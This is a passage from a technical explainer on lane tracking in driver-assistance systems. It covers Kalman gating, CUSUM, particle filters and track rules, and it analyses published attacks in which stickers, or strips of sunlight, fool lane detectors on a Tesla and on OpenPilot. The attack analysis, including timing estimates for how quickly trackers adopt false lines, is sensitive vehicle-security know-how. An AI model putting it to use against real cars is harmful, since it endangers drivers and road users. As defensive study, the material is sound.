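The test does reduce the worst case considerably. In the steady state, each frame moves the estimate by √Q times u. If there is no alarm during N frames, the values of u can add up to at most h + kN, so the estimate can move by at most

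√Q × (h + kN)

Over 50 frames, this is 0.02 × (10 + 25) = 0.70 m, compared with 2.6 m for the gate alone. The 0.70 m is just inside the 0.735 m mark in the example lane, but would be far too much in a 2.7 m lane.

Murguia and Ruths analyse a version that adds up squared innovations, so it responds to unusually large errors in any direction. In the long run, it reduces the worst-case error by a factor of √(γ/b), where b is the allowance subtracted in each frame. For two sensors and false-alarm rates between 10% and 1%, their formula gives a factor of 1.5 to 2.1. With one sensor, a 1% gate and b close to its minimum of 1, the factor is about 2.6, which would cut the example's 1 m/s to about 0.4 m/s.

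Schön and colleagues tested CUSUM on real traffic data to detect when other vehicles left their lanes. Their system estimated the road's curvature partly from the movement of vehicles ahead, which fails when one of them changes lanes. In 35 minutes of driving, CUSUM detected 35 lane departures, missed 3 and raised 27 false alarms, mostly in sharp bends. They considered the false alarms acceptable because each one only made the curvature estimate slightly noisier. The same rate would be a serious problem for a lane-keeping system that stopped using a line after every alarm.

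The method for repairing the estimate would also be useful for lane lines. When CUSUM raises an alarm, it also gives an estimate of when the change began, which is the last time the sum was zero. The software stores recent measurements, so it can rerun the filter from that moment with a better model. A lane tracker could rerun its filter without the suspect line, which would remove the error that had built up before the alarm. It would still need another source for the lane's position during that period.

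### Checking detections against the car's own motion

The one-dimensional filter treats all sideways movement alike. A line may move in the image because the car is changing lanes, the road is bending or the detection is wrong. A tracker that also uses speed and yaw rate can predict the movement caused by a lane change, so the innovation mostly reflects bends in the road and detection errors. The designer can then choose a smaller Q without rejecting the true line in every lane change.

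The prediction also tests whether a detected line behaves like something fixed to the ground. Suppose a point on the line appears to be 30 m ahead and 0.45 m to the left. If the car drives straight on, that point should be 28.6 m ahead in the next frame and still 0.45 m to the left. About a second later, it should be beside the car.

A false marking passes this test because it is also fixed to the ground. Paint, tar, stickers and old traces move through the image exactly as a real line in the same place would. If a false line curves away smoothly, the tracker can predict each new part of it from the part before, and the innovations stay small. The tracker then has a chance to detect it only when it first appears or when it replaces the true line.

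A detection error that changes with the camera's viewpoint may fail the test. Suppose the road is straight and the car is parallel to it, but in every frame the network outputs the same false bend, which starts beside the car and has a curvature of 0.001 per metre. If the bend were real and the car drove straight on, the line's heading would change by 0.08° per frame. After one second, the line beside the car would be 0.39 m to the side of its original position, at an angle of 1.6°. The network instead keeps outputting zero offset and zero heading.

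This contradiction is too small for a gate to detect in a single frame, but it has the same sign every time, so CUSUM or a comparison over a longer interval could find it. Two conditions can hide it:

- **The error is a constant sideways shift.** A line that the software always places 0.3 m too far left moves just like a real line in that position.
- **The car follows the false bend.** Its yaw rate then matches the reported curvature, so the tracker predicts zero offset and zero heading, which is what the network reports. The test works best before the system has begun to steer.

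A tracker with more states can also absorb more errors into its estimates. In the one-dimensional filter, a line that drifts away at 0.29 m/s causes a lasting innovation of 8 cm. A tracker that estimates the heading can fit the same drift as an angle of 0.6° between car and lane. Once its heading estimate has adapted, the innovations almost disappear, leaving almost nothing for CUSUM to add up. The limits of 1 m/s and 0.70 m therefore do not carry over directly to the five-state tracker. To keep the test effective, the designer has to use the yaw rate and the road-design limits to restrict how quickly the heading and curvature may change.

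More information about the car's movement improves the estimate in ordinary driving. Lundquist and Schön, in *Road geometry estimation and vehicle tracking using a single track model*, added the yaw rate, the steering angle and the car's sideways slip to a road tracker. During nine minutes on a Swedish country road, without using data from vehicles ahead, the typical curvature error was 0.00054 per metre for the camera alone, 0.00050 with a simpler tracker and 0.00039 with the fuller model. At 30 m, these errors would move the line by 0.24, 0.22 and 0.17 m. On a highway, the fuller model made little difference because the camera's error was already small.

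The improvement depends on the car's path being independent evidence about the road. When a driver steers round a real bend, the yaw rate is evidence of the bend even if the markings are faint. But if a lane-keeping system steers by a false bend, the yaw rate matches that bend too, so software that uses the car's motion in this way has to distinguish the driver's steering from the system's.

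## Particle filters, and how a lane track starts, ends and restarts

A Kalman filter describes the lane by one best estimate and a spread around it. If the camera sees two possible left lines half a metre apart, the filter can follow one of them or blend them into a position where there is no line. A particle filter stores many complete guesses about the lane, called particles, so it can keep some on each line.

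Isard and Blake developed the method in the 1990s to follow outlines in cluttered images. Southall and Taylor applied it to highway lanes in 2001 in *Stochastic road shape estimation*, and most of the lane trackers described here date from the following decade.

### One cycle of the filter

In the tracker of Danescu and Nedevschi (2009), in *Probabilistic Lane Tracking in Difficult Road Scenarios Using Stereovision*, each particle is a list of seven numbers, including the lane's width, curvature and lateral offset. For every camera frame, the software takes these steps:

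1. **Resample.** It draws a new set of particles from the old one, with chances proportional to their weights. In a set of 200, a particle with 3% of the total weight appears about six times in the new set, and one with 0.1% usually disappears.
2. **Move.** It shifts every particle to allow for the car's speed and yaw rate, much as a Kalman filter predicts its single estimate.
3. **Scatter.** It adds a small random change to each particle, because the road may do something the equations leave out.
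4. **Weigh.** It projects each particle's lane lines into the camera image and gives the particle a higher weight the better they match.
5. **Normalise.** It scales the weights so that they add up to 1.

The weighing step decides which markings count as evidence. In an earlier paper on the same tracker, *A Stereovision-Based Probabilistic Lane Tracker for Difficult Road Scenarios*, Danescu, Nedevschi and colleagues check that points on the guessed lane boundary fall on edges in the image and that points just inside it do not. A false line slightly inside the true one can therefore lower the true lane's score even when the true line is fully visible. Kerbs can counter this, because the car's two cameras can measure a kerb's height, which paint cannot imitate.

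Computing time is not much of an obstacle. The tracker needed 9.6 ms per frame plus 0.0075 ms per particle on a 2 GHz processor, or 11 ms for its 200 particles. With 2,000 particles it would take about 25 ms, half the time between two frames of the example car's camera. Southall and Taylor used 2,000 particles, first 550 to estimate the car's position and the lane width from the nearby road, where bends barely show, and then another 1,450 to add the curvature.

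Resampling alone would eventually leave every particle near the same lane, so both trackers add new particles in each frame. Danescu and colleagues draw 10% of their particles at random from the whole range of possible lanes, and Southall and Taylor draw 5% from a range of reasonable road shapes. Southall and Taylor also set 15% of the particles in their curvature stage to the curvature of the car's current path. If a lane-keeping system were steering the car along a false bend, this would put extra particles on that bend.

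### A true line and a false one

Suppose the true left line is 1.8 m from the example car and a false marking runs parallel to it, 0.5 m closer to the car. For simplicity, each of 200 particles stores only the distance to the left line. In every frame, 180 particles come from resampling and 20 are drawn at random, evenly between 0 and 4 m. A particle within 0.2 m of either line counts as on it, so on average two random particles land on each line.

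Let a particle's weight be 0.8 on the true line, 0.4 on the fainter false one and 0.1 on bare road. If a line had a share s of the total weight in the last frame, its new share is

w × (0.9s + 0.01) / total

where w is the weight of a particle on that line, and the total is the sum of the same expression for both lines and the bare road (for which 0.08 replaces 0.01).

While both lines are visible, the true line holds 98% of the weight and the false line about 1%. Then something hides the true line, and its particles get only 0.1, the same as particles on bare road. In the first frame, the true line's product is 0.1 × 0.89 = 0.089 and the false line's is 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008. Bare road contributes 0.009, so the true line, the false line and bare road now hold 84%, 7% and 9% of the weight.

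| Situation | True line | False line | Bare road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lines visible for some time | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| True line hidden for 1 frame | 84% | 7% | 9% |
| Hidden for 2 frames | 62% | 25% | 13% |
| Hidden for 3 frames | 33% | 55% | 11% |
| Hidden for 5 frames | 4% | 92% | 5% |
| Visible again for 1 frame | 9% | 88% | 3% |
| Visible again for 3 frames | 32% | 66% | 2% |
| Visible again for 5 frames | 65% | 33% | 2% |

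The false line takes the lead after three frames, or 0.15 s. This delay is the same whether the car has followed the true line for a second or an hour, because the random particles keep the true line's share from rising above 98%. They also let the true line regain the lead within six frames of reappearing, however long it was hidden.

Without random particles, the ratio of particles on the true line to particles on the false one would double in every frame while both lines were visible. With 200 particles, the false line would probably have none left after about half a second, and the filter would no longer switch to it when the true line was hidden. But the filter would then be just as slow to find a real new line, for example after a lane change.

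The gated Kalman filter in the previous section rejected a line 0.5 m away for 3.2 s. The particle filter switches about 20 times sooner, and the distance between the lines hardly matters because random particles land everywhere. These delays depend on the invented weights, and a tracker that scored a faint marking lower would take longer to switch. But with any weights, the filter eventually follows the line with steadily better evidence.

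While the weight is shifting, the software has to report one position. Southall and Taylor use the average of all the particles. After three hidden frames, the particles on the two lines average 1.49 m, which is on the bare road between them. Reporting only the heavier group avoids this, but the estimate then jumps by 0.5 m in a single frame. A later check could at least detect that jump.

### Geometric limits as weights

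A particle filter can apply geometric limits before it produces a lane estimate. Danescu and colleagues give zero weight to any particle whose lane is too narrow, too wide or too far from the car, so that particle has no successors in the next frame.

Suppose the right line in the example is 1.8 m to the other side. The false left line then makes the lane 3.1 m wide, which is within the absolute limits of 2.7 and 4.5 m used earlier. If the false line were 1 m closer than the true one, the lane would be 2.6 m wide, so the false line's particles would get zero weight in every frame, however clear the marking.

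A softer version multiplies the weight by a factor below 1. If the software halves the weight of particles on the false line because of their unusual width, the false line takes six frames to gain the lead instead of three. With a factor below a quarter, it never does, because its particles score less than those on bare road. The particles gradually spread out instead, which indicates that the filter has lost the lane. However, a real lane of the same unusual width, such as one through roadworks, gets the same penalty.

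Other trackers build in the limits differently. Southall and Taylor keep each number in a particle within physically realistic bounds when they predict the next frame. In *Vision in and out of Vehicles*, Fletcher, Apostoloff and colleagues use plausible road shape as a cue, alongside lane-mark edges, consistent road colour and the vanishing point, where parallel lines meet in the image.

None of these versions is stricter than the limits. For example, the limits allow a bend of 437 m radius at 100 km/h, so the particles for a false bend of that radius keep their full weight.

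### What the early trackers achieved

Apostoloff and Zelinsky's lane tracker, described in *Robust vision based lane tracking using multiple cues and particle filtering* (2003), ran at 15 frames a second. They report that it coped with shadows, unreliable markings, dramatic changes in lighting and sudden changes in road type. Fletcher and colleagues, describing the same project, say it also coped with misleading lines, but their evidence is a set of example images. Southall and Taylor ran their tracker on several hours of highway data but gave no accuracy figures because they had no reliable record of the lane's true position. They noticed that the curvature estimate lagged when the car entered or left a bend.

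*Robust Lane Tracking with Multi-mode Observation Model and Particle Filtering* compares a particle filter with a Kalman filter on five videos with hand-marked lanes. The particle filter had the smaller error in 14 of 20 comparisons. In the clearest case, its typical error in the right line's position was 2.4 pixels, against 6.0 for the Kalman filter. In one video, side roads join the main road and there are no lane markings near the junctions. The detector often picked a strong background edge there, and when this lasted several frames, the Kalman filter settled on that edge and never recovered.

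The comparison is less favourable to particle filters than it looks. Each video lasts only three to five seconds. The Kalman filter got only the most visible line in each frame, while the particle filter got every line above a threshold, so some of the improvement may come from the extra candidates. *Robust Lane Tracking with Multi-mode Observation Model and Particle Filtering* also gives a candidate more weight the closer it is to the car. Under that rule, the false line in the example, at 1.3 m, would get about 1.4 times the weight of the true one at 1.8 m.

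More camera cues don't necessarily help against a false marking, since the same marking can produce edges, contrast and a plausible shape. A map is more independent of the camera image. Smuda, Schweiger and colleagues (2006) combined a digital map with image cues to estimate the road up to 100 m ahead in *Multiple Cue Data Fusion with Particle Filters for Road Course Detection*. Such a map could lower the weight of a false bend on a straight road. To choose between lines half a metre apart, the car would also need to know its position to well under half a metre.

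Kalman filters are still used. Elster and Henrysson's 2026 road estimator predicts with an extended Kalman filter and updates with a cubature Kalman filter. Both can handle nonlinear equations, but each keeps a single estimate with a spread around it.

### Confirming and deleting a track

A tracker that follows individual lines needs rules for when a detection becomes a track and when the track ends. Tying each track to a physical line, rather than to the label "left" or "right", avoids a common problem during lane changes. In a MathWorks example, the detector always reports two markings on each side of the car, so the reported positions jump when the car changes lanes. A multi-lane tracker can still follow the same painted lines.

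A typical rule confirms a track after detections in a minimum number of frames, such as three out of five. If reflections produce a matching false detection in 10% of frames at random, the rule has a 0.9% chance of confirming a false track over five frames. A line that the camera detects in 90% of frames has a 99% chance of being confirmed. The rule is therefore good at removing flicker, but it confirms false markings on the road as easily as real ones because the camera detects both steadily.

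The software usually deletes a track after several misses in a row. Suppose the camera detects a worn line in only half of the frames, at random. If five misses in a row end the track, it lasts about three seconds on average. If ten are needed, it lasts about 100 seconds, but when a line really ends, the software may steer by prediction alone for half a second before deleting the track.

Gackstatter and colleagues avoid some of these interruptions by continuously maintaining a chosen number of lane lines. Their model still supplies plausible lines when the detector fails or a turning lane begins.

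Danescu and colleagues replace confirmation and deletion with a test of the whole particle set. They first tried accepting a lane when the particles clustered tightly, but found that particles cluster even when the image evidence is weak. Their final test accepts the lane if the average weight of the tracked particles is more than 10 times that of the random ones. A new lane passes after two or three frames. Passing means that the image supports the tracked lane far better than an arbitrary one, which would also be true of a lane tracked along a clear false marking.

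### Why a new track has no protection

A new track has no past position to compare detections with, so it cannot reject jumps. Suppose the one-dimensional Kalman filter from the previous section restarts with an initial standard deviation of 1 m for the line's position. Its first gate extends 2.6 m to either side and its gain is 0.99, so the first detection almost entirely determines the estimate.

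After that single update, the gate shrinks to 0.37 m. If the first detection came from the false line, the true line 0.5 m away is now outside the gate, and the filter will keep rejecting it as long as it receives detections of the false line.

Deletion rules can make a tracker switch to a false line much sooner than the gradual widening of the gate during coasting does. Suppose the tracker deletes a line after ten consecutive misses and then confirms a new one after three detections. If the true line disappears while a false one is visible, the false line becomes the track after 13 frames, or 0.65 s, compared with 3.2 s through gate widening. That leaves 1.85 s of the 2.5 s limit, and a system within ISO's limits on sideways acceleration can move the car 0.735 m in just under one second.

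One remedy is to keep the deleted track's prediction for a while and test new tracks against it. In the example, the old gate would have grown to only 0.34 m after 13 frames, so a line 0.5 m away would still fail the test. The tracker would need exceptions for lane changes and real shifts in the road, and each exception could also let a false line through.

When the markings on one side disappear, a tracker can also use the opposite line to keep estimating the lane. When Southall and Taylor's car passed an on-ramp with no markings on its right, the tracker followed the left line and held the lane width constant until the right-hand markings returned. Single-sided centring uses the same idea. The method fails if the remaining line is a false detection, and at an intersection both lines may be missing.

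### The Tesla experiments of 2019 and 2021

Tencent Keen Security Lab tested this situation on a Tesla Model S with software version 2018.6.1. Besides the filtering, parameter checks and lane histories mentioned earlier, its 2019 report describes how the software searched the neural network's output for lines along a virtual grid and represented them with control points. The controller received the positions of the road shoulders as well as the lane histories. The car therefore had a version of most of the protections described so far, though the report's text gives no thresholds for them.

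Hiding a lane line required a conspicuous patch on the road. Similarly, in tests with altered camera images, strong interference erased the left line, but milder interference barely changed the output.

In the intersection, the software followed a few small stickers as a lane line. According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, by the time the car reached the middle, the software had also taken a real marking that should have been on the car's left as its right-hand boundary. From then on, real paint supported the error. The oncoming lane has a normal width, parallel sides and a legal curvature, so no check on lane shape would reject it.

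*Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021) is a fuller study of the same car and software version. With automatic steering on and an average speed above 40 km/h, the car crossed an intersection, moved 5.1 m sideways into the oncoming lane and continued there without any action by the driver. The paper gives no success rate over repeated attempts, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how likely it is.

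A car that stays within ISO's cap of 3 m/s² needs at least 1.8 s to move 5.1 m sideways, or 2.6 s if it also straightens out at the end. At 20 frames a second, a tracker would have had 37 to 52 lane estimates in which to compare the new line with the old lane.

### Would the proposed defences have worked?

Jing and colleagues propose rejecting lines that are much smaller than normal markings or turn too sharply, but they report no test of either rule.

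A size limit suits this case well because the stickers had to be small to escape the driver's notice. The software would have to measure them in the camera image, because in the paper's image tests a barely visible mark produced a clear lane line in the network's output, which would pass a size check. The limit would also have to allow worn lines, dotted guide lines through junctions and the small raised dots that mark lanes on some American highways. A full-sized false line would pass, although a driver would be more likely to see it.

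The limit on sharpness is weaker. At 40 km/h, the design rules used earlier allow a radius of 55 m. A car can move 5.1 m sideways and straighten out on two opposite arcs of that radius in about 33 m, or 3 s. A wide intersection has room for this, so a false path into the oncoming lane can stay within the limit. In a narrow intersection, the same shift would need a tighter curve, which might exceed the limit. But a strict limit would also reject many real guide lines for turning traffic, which bend most sharply at intersections.

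Jing and colleagues also suggest training the network on images with false markings, using oncoming traffic and other sensors to judge the lane, and warning the driver when a line looks abnormal. The 2019 report proposes that the car recognise and ignore lines that lead into the oncoming lane. That addresses the error more directly than a test of the line's size or shape.

A tracker could help by remembering which line separated the two directions of traffic. The car had correctly detected this line on its left before the intersection. At 40 km/h, a yaw-rate error of 0.08° per second would shift the predicted line by only about 7 cm in three seconds, and an initial heading error of 0.3° would add about 17 cm. Carrying the line across an intersection therefore seems feasible. An ordinary gate would not help, because a tracker that allows for the car's movement would correctly predict that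 the line is now on the right. The software would need an explicit rule that the car must not cross that line. The method would also fail if the car had no reliable track of the line before the intersection.

Tesla confirmed to Jing and colleagues that the markings could change how the car behaves under automatic steering. It stressed that drivers must pay full attention and mentioned no plan for a fix. Both studies used 2018 software, so they do not show whether Tesla's later systems would follow the same stickers.

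## Measured effect of tracking on false detections

The limits in the previous sections come from calculations with invented filter settings. Experiments are needed to measure how often a tracker stops the false lines that real detectors report. The most direct test is in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), whose 2026 revision compares a Kalman tracker with several ways of cleaning up the camera image.

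### False lines made of sunlight

The false markings in these experiments are strips of sunlight, which the paper calls "negative shadows". An object beside the road casts a shadow across the road, and openings in the object let through sunlight that looks like painted lines. A fence or canopy could produce something similar by accident.

The researchers first added such strips to road images and ran three lane detectors on them: CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet. In one batch of 2,000 variations, 403 fooled TwinLiteNet, 263 fooled CLRerNet and 211 fooled HybridNets. Such differences are common. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models* compared four types of detector under three physical attacks and found some types highly vulnerable to particular attacks.

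The researchers then tested a complete system, OpenPilot 0.9.5, in three settings:

- **Simulation.** The car missed a left turn, drifted into the oncoming lane or ran off the road. In the first two scenarios, up to 100% of runs ended in a violation.
- **A miniature road.** The researchers moved OpenPilot's camera unit along a model road 1.65 m long, and it took the strips for lane lines.
- **A real car.** In a closed area, a Honda Civic left its lane and hit cardboard barriers. The paper describes one such sequence and gives no speed or success rate. The real lines were only 1.6 m apart, less than the width of the car, so a lower width limit of 2.7 m would have rejected the true lane too.

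In the simulation, a single false line never caused a violation, because the car used the kerb or the real markings instead. Violations occurred only with two parallel false lines, which together looked like a lane and would pass a parallelism check.

A check against a remembered lane width might do better, at least briefly. On the miniature road and in the real car, OpenPilot first paired a false line with a real one and only later used both false lines. The first pairing would normally change the lane width. The paper doesn't report the widths or test such a check.

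Drivers may not notice the strips either. The researchers showed simulated drives to 60 people and asked them to press a key whenever something looked abnormal. The participants missed the strips in 80% of trials on a dry road and 85% on a wet one, although the car was moving at only 8 to 10 km/h. A driver would probably react to the car's movement rather than the marking, so most of the 2.5 s reaction time would pass after the car begins to drift.

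### What the tracking result measures

The researchers tested the defences on the same three detectors. They used only frames in which the detector had already identified a false line as a lane line, applied one defence at a time, and counted how often it prevented the false detection.

| Defence | Share of successful false lines stopped |
|---|---|
| Kalman tracking over several frames | 58.5–68.0% |
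| JPEG compression at the lowest quality | about 39–45% |
| JPEG compression at quality 30 or higher | usually below 25% |
| Fewer brightness levels (4–5 bits per colour) | about 10–18% |
| Added noise or median blur | close to 0% |

Tracking was clearly the best of these methods and, unlike the strongest compression, it doesn't damage the image. However, it still let through about a third to two-fifths of the false lines.

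These percentages are shares of the markings that had fooled the detector. This is the right basis for judging a deliberate attack, because an attacker would choose a marking that works. The overall risk from accidental patterns is lower. As an illustration, 403 of the original 2,000 variations fooled TwinLiteNet. If a tracker stopped 58.5% of those, 167 would remain, or about 8% of the 2,000. The paper does not report tracking results for that batch.

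Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, tested lane detectors on 14 kinds of misleading but ordinary conditions, including shadows, reflections and tyre marks. Accuracy fell by 5.27% on average and by 7.20% for shadows, which had the largest effect. In simulated drives with complete driving systems, including OpenPilot, some of these conditions led to accidents. The accuracy figures are for detectors alone, so they don't show how many of the errors a tracker would have removed.

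The Kalman result is hard to apply to another car because the paper and its appendices give no filter settings, such as the process variance, the gate or the number of frames, and don't define when the tracker counts as having accepted a line. Those choices could change the result completely. The example filter in the section on Kalman tracking accepted a jump of 0.25 m but at first rejected one of 0.5 m. The success rate of 58.5 to 68.0% may therefore largely reflect how far the false lines were from the true ones.

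The measured effect also depends on the length of the test sequences. At 100 km/h, a marking first detected 40 m ahead stays in view for 1.4 s, or 29 frames. If the true line is hidden, the gate widens and may accept a false line a second after first rejecting it. A test that stopped after a few frames would count that line as rejected.

The researchers also left the tracker out of their search for effective strips. Their search algorithm scored strips only by how the three detectors responded, and they report no second search with the tracker included. An attack designed with the tracker in mind would presumably succeed more often, but the paper gives no way to estimate how much more.

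### Turning the tracker off

Developers can test tracking more cleanly on ordinary detection errors, because they can run the same recordings with and without it. In *WASABI*, Uchida, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison at the carmaker Sony Honda Mobility. Ten times a second, their software tidies up a neural network's map of all the lanes around the car.

It has two main parts. A tracker matches lanes between frames, confirms a new lane after three matches in a row, and keeps a lane for a while when the network misses it. Separate geometric stages remove duplicates, delete connections that don't fit together, and select lanes by their length, direction and distance from the car. On 16 recorded sequences, the number of false lanes was as follows:

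| Version | False lanes |
|---|---|
| Network output without any processing | 328,459 |
| Tracking only | 356,097 |
| Geometric stages only | 247,668 |
| Tracking and geometric stages | 247,639 |

Tracking alone increased the number of false lanes by 8%, because the tracker kept repeating duplicates and false lanes. Adding the tracker to the geometric stages removed only 29 more false lanes and withheld 7,058 correct ones, mainly because each new lane needed three matches first.

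The tracker made the output slightly steadier. Connections between lanes appeared or disappeared in 0.134% of frame-to-frame comparisons with tracking and 0.142% without. The average sideways error was 0.95 m in both cases. Uchida and colleagues conclude that tracking produced the largest gain in the accuracy of these connections, but their own comparison gives a score of 0.948 with tracking and 0.942 without.

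This is good evidence that a tracker doesn't remove persistent errors just by tracking them for longer. It is weaker evidence about small displacements, because the test counted a lane as correct if it was within 3 m of the true one. An error of 0.735 m would not appear in the table. The tracker's settings also favoured keeping lanes. After detecting a lane 30 times, it could keep that lane through 30 misses. A stricter rule might have repeated fewer false lanes but lost more real ones.

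### Earlier attacks on object trackers

Research on tracking other vehicles gives some idea of what happens when an attacker takes the tracker into account. The main experiments, from 2019 to 2021, are only an analogy for lane lines, but their trackers use the same Kalman filters, gates and rules for starting and ending tracks as lane trackers.

In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied a tracker that started a track after 6 detections and deleted it after 60 misses, or 2 s of video. An attack that hid a vehicle from the detector had to succeed in about 60 consecutive frames to erase the vehicle from the tracker. The paper gives the required success rate as over 98%. Even at 98% per frame, the chance of 60 successes in a row is only 30% if the frames are independent. Physical attacks at the time had a success rate of about 70% in road tests.

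The researchers then targeted the tracker by making the detector report the vehicle slightly to one side of its true position, close enough for the tracker to accept the detection. This gave the track a false sideways velocity, so its predicted position moved away from the real vehicle. When the detector again reported the vehicle's true position, that detection no longer matched the track.

On 20 video clips, the attack needed two to three altered frames on average. With three, it worked nearly every time, while hiding the vehicle worked at most 25% of the time. One altered frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on the filter's noise setting. The false track could then last another 2 s without any matching detection.

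A lane tracker that estimates heading has a similar weakness. If a few false detections turn its heading estimate and it then coasts, the predicted line drifts away from the real one. But Jia and colleagues altered individual frames of recorded video, while a marking on the road can't change its appearance at a chosen moment. A lane tracker can also rely on real lines staying fixed to the ground, whereas a vehicle tracker has to allow for changes in speed and direction.

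A strict gate doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated false echoes in a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Their tracker combined lidar with camera images five times a second and used a 99% chi-square gate. They tried two scenes:

- At an intersection, they inserted ten groups of false echoes over 2 s. Eight produced false detections that passed the gate, and the tracker predicted a collision in just over 1 s.
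- On a highway, the tracker already had a reliable track of the car ahead. Five groups over 1 s shifted that track until the car appeared to be accelerating away.

Two scenes are too few to calculate a success rate, but they show why the 99% figure, which applies only to correct measurements, can't be used to estimate how many false measurements the gate rejects. That number depends on how closely the false measurements follow the prediction.

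In *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020) altered the camera measurements in a simulated collision-warning system and left the radar measurements unchanged. They could produce the wrong warning at a chosen time if they began shifting the measurements 25 steps (1.25 s) in advance, but the attack failed without this preparation. They knew the filter's settings and changed its inputs directly, which is much easier than producing the same sequence of measurements with paint. They also allowed false distances of any value up to 75 m, a far looser limit than a gate would impose.

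More recent work also finds that consistent errors are hard to filter out. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports that a detector that combines several frames filtered out attacks whose effects varied from frame to frame. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a pattern on another vehicle caused errors that changed smoothly with the viewing angle. These errors passed through tracking and prediction, with a success rate of up to 87.5% on recorded drives. False lane markings also tend to cause consistent errors, because they are fixed to the road.

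Even a check designed to find inconsistencies over time can fail. *FlyTrap* (2025) tested one called PercepGuard against attacks on cameras that follow a moving target. PercepGuard flagged only 2.8% of the attacks in one version, which is lower than its published false-alarm rate of 5% in normal operation.

### Checking the image along the detected line

A tracker compares the positions of detected lines but doesn't use the pixels along them, which contain further evidence of whether a line is real. In the sunlight experiments, reducing the contrast of the bright strip removed 84 to 99% of the successful false lines, while the same change to another piece of road removed 1.5 to 18%. This wasn't a practical defence, because the researchers already knew which line was false. But a small network can examine the pixels along every line that the detector reports.

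Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, built such a check. It works on one frame at a time:

1. The software fits a cubic polynomial to the points of a detected line.
2. At each point along the curve, it takes a narrow row of pixels at right angles to the curve.
3. It stacks these rows into a small image in which the line runs straight up the middle, whatever its original bend.
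4. A network with three layers classifies the line in this image as real or false.

Xu and colleagues trained the network with labelled lane lines as real examples. The false examples were curves that started on a real line and then left it. This makes the network directly relevant to false bends that pass the curvature limit but run over bare asphalt.

The check was tested against two kinds of attack on the lane detector LaneNet. A bounded attack can change any pixel in the image, but only slightly, while a patch attack can make unlimited changes within a small area. The check detected 96% of false lines from bounded attacks and 98% from patch attacks, while keeping at least 95% of true lines. When the bounded attack also tried to fool the checking network, detection fell to 90%.

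The result depends on how many lost true lines are acceptable. The table gives the share of false lines that the check missed at different settings. "Adaptive" attacks also targeted the checking network.

| True lines rejected | Bounded attack | Adaptive bounded attack | Adaptive patch, fixed size | Adaptive patch, scaled with distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
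| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

When set to reject 1% of true lines, as a 99% gate does, the check missed half the false lines from the adaptive bounded attack. When set to reject 5%, it would drop each true line about once a second on a camera running at 20 frames a second.

Tracking could reduce both errors by combining results from several frames. For example, the software could discard a line only if the network rejects it in at least three of five frames. If the network rejects 90% of false lines and 5% of true ones, and its errors are independent, this rule discards 99% of false lines and 0.1% of true ones. But a worn line looks worn in every frame, so the errors would be far from independent. Xu and colleagues didn't test a sequence of frames.

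A stronger attack might also lower the 90% figure. Xu and colleagues attacked the detector first and the checking network second, because the step that straightens the line prevented them from attacking both networks at once. They suggest a combined attack, which might be stronger, as future work. Repeating the two steps up to four times didn't help the attack, and the share of missed false lines fell to 4.4%.

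The check slowed the whole process slightly, from 29.8 to 27 frames a second on one graphics card. An even simpler network, with only linear layers, missed 88 to 97% of false lines.

The method's performance on the road would depend on the type of false marking. Sato and colleagues' patches bent the detected lines away from the paint, so the straightened image would show no normal line in the middle. The method should work well on such patches, although Xu and colleagues tested much smaller ones. A strip of sunlight or a painted false line is harder to reject, because the straightened image would contain a bright stripe much like a real marking. Nothing in the training examples would lead the network to reject such a stripe. A tracker could still reject it if the stripe appeared far enough from the old line.

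The checking network has nothing to examine when a line is hidden, but the sudden loss of a tracked line can trigger an alarm. *AdROD* (2026) runs a slower, more robust set of detectors when a tracked vehicle suddenly disappears from the detections and stays missing for more than a set number of frames. A lane-keeping system could do the same when a clear line vanishes. This alarm would be more prone to false alerts than the one for vehicles, because lane lines also end at junctions, wear away and disappear behind traffic.

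## Steering systems that no longer rely on detected lane lines

The checks described so far all apply to detected lane lines. Some newer systems steer without them, using a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs the path the car should follow, or even the steering commands.

### How OpenPilot stopped steering by lane lines

By default, early versions of OpenPilot blended two fitted lines with a path from the network, using the weights described in the section on lane width. From version 0.8.15, released in 2022, path planning used the network's output "instead of lane lines at all times", according to NewReleases' *github commaai/openpilot v0.8.15*, a copy of the changelog. The network had learned to predict where human drivers would go, so the code had no rule for staying midway between two markings.

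Some explicit planning remained at first. The network predicted where a human driver would be, and an optimiser (model predictive control) calculated how the car could get there. *Releases* records that from version 0.9.6 the network output the steering curvature directly. The developers kept using the optimiser to prepare training examples until version 0.10 in August 2025, when, according to *openpilot 0.10*, they removed it from training too.

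Version 0.11 followed in March 2026, according to *comma.ai openpilot*, an independent guide. The developers describe its training and use in *openpilot 0.11*:

1. They train a large network, called a world model, on 2.5 million minutes of driving video. Given recent images and a steering or acceleration command, it generates the images that would come next.
2. A much smaller driving network practises in these generated scenes. The world model has information about where the drive leads and suggests what to do at each moment, and the driving network learns to give the same answers. The developers add disturbances, such as delayed steering, so that it also learns to recover from errors.
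3. In the car, the driving network chooses the steering from the last two seconds of images. Another network still estimates lane lines and road edges, but the software uses them only for display.

False lines can still mislead these systems. The strips of sunlight described in the previous section misled version 0.9.5, which had already stopped steering by lane lines. Human drivers mostly stay between painted lines, so a network that imitates them can learn to follow those lines and marks that look like them.

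### What each check can still measure

A path is a single curve, so it has no width and nothing to be parallel to. Those checks need lane lines from somewhere else. If the software still estimates them, it can measure how far the path is from the middle of the lane at distance x:

d(x) = y_path(x) − (y_L(x) + y_R(x))/2

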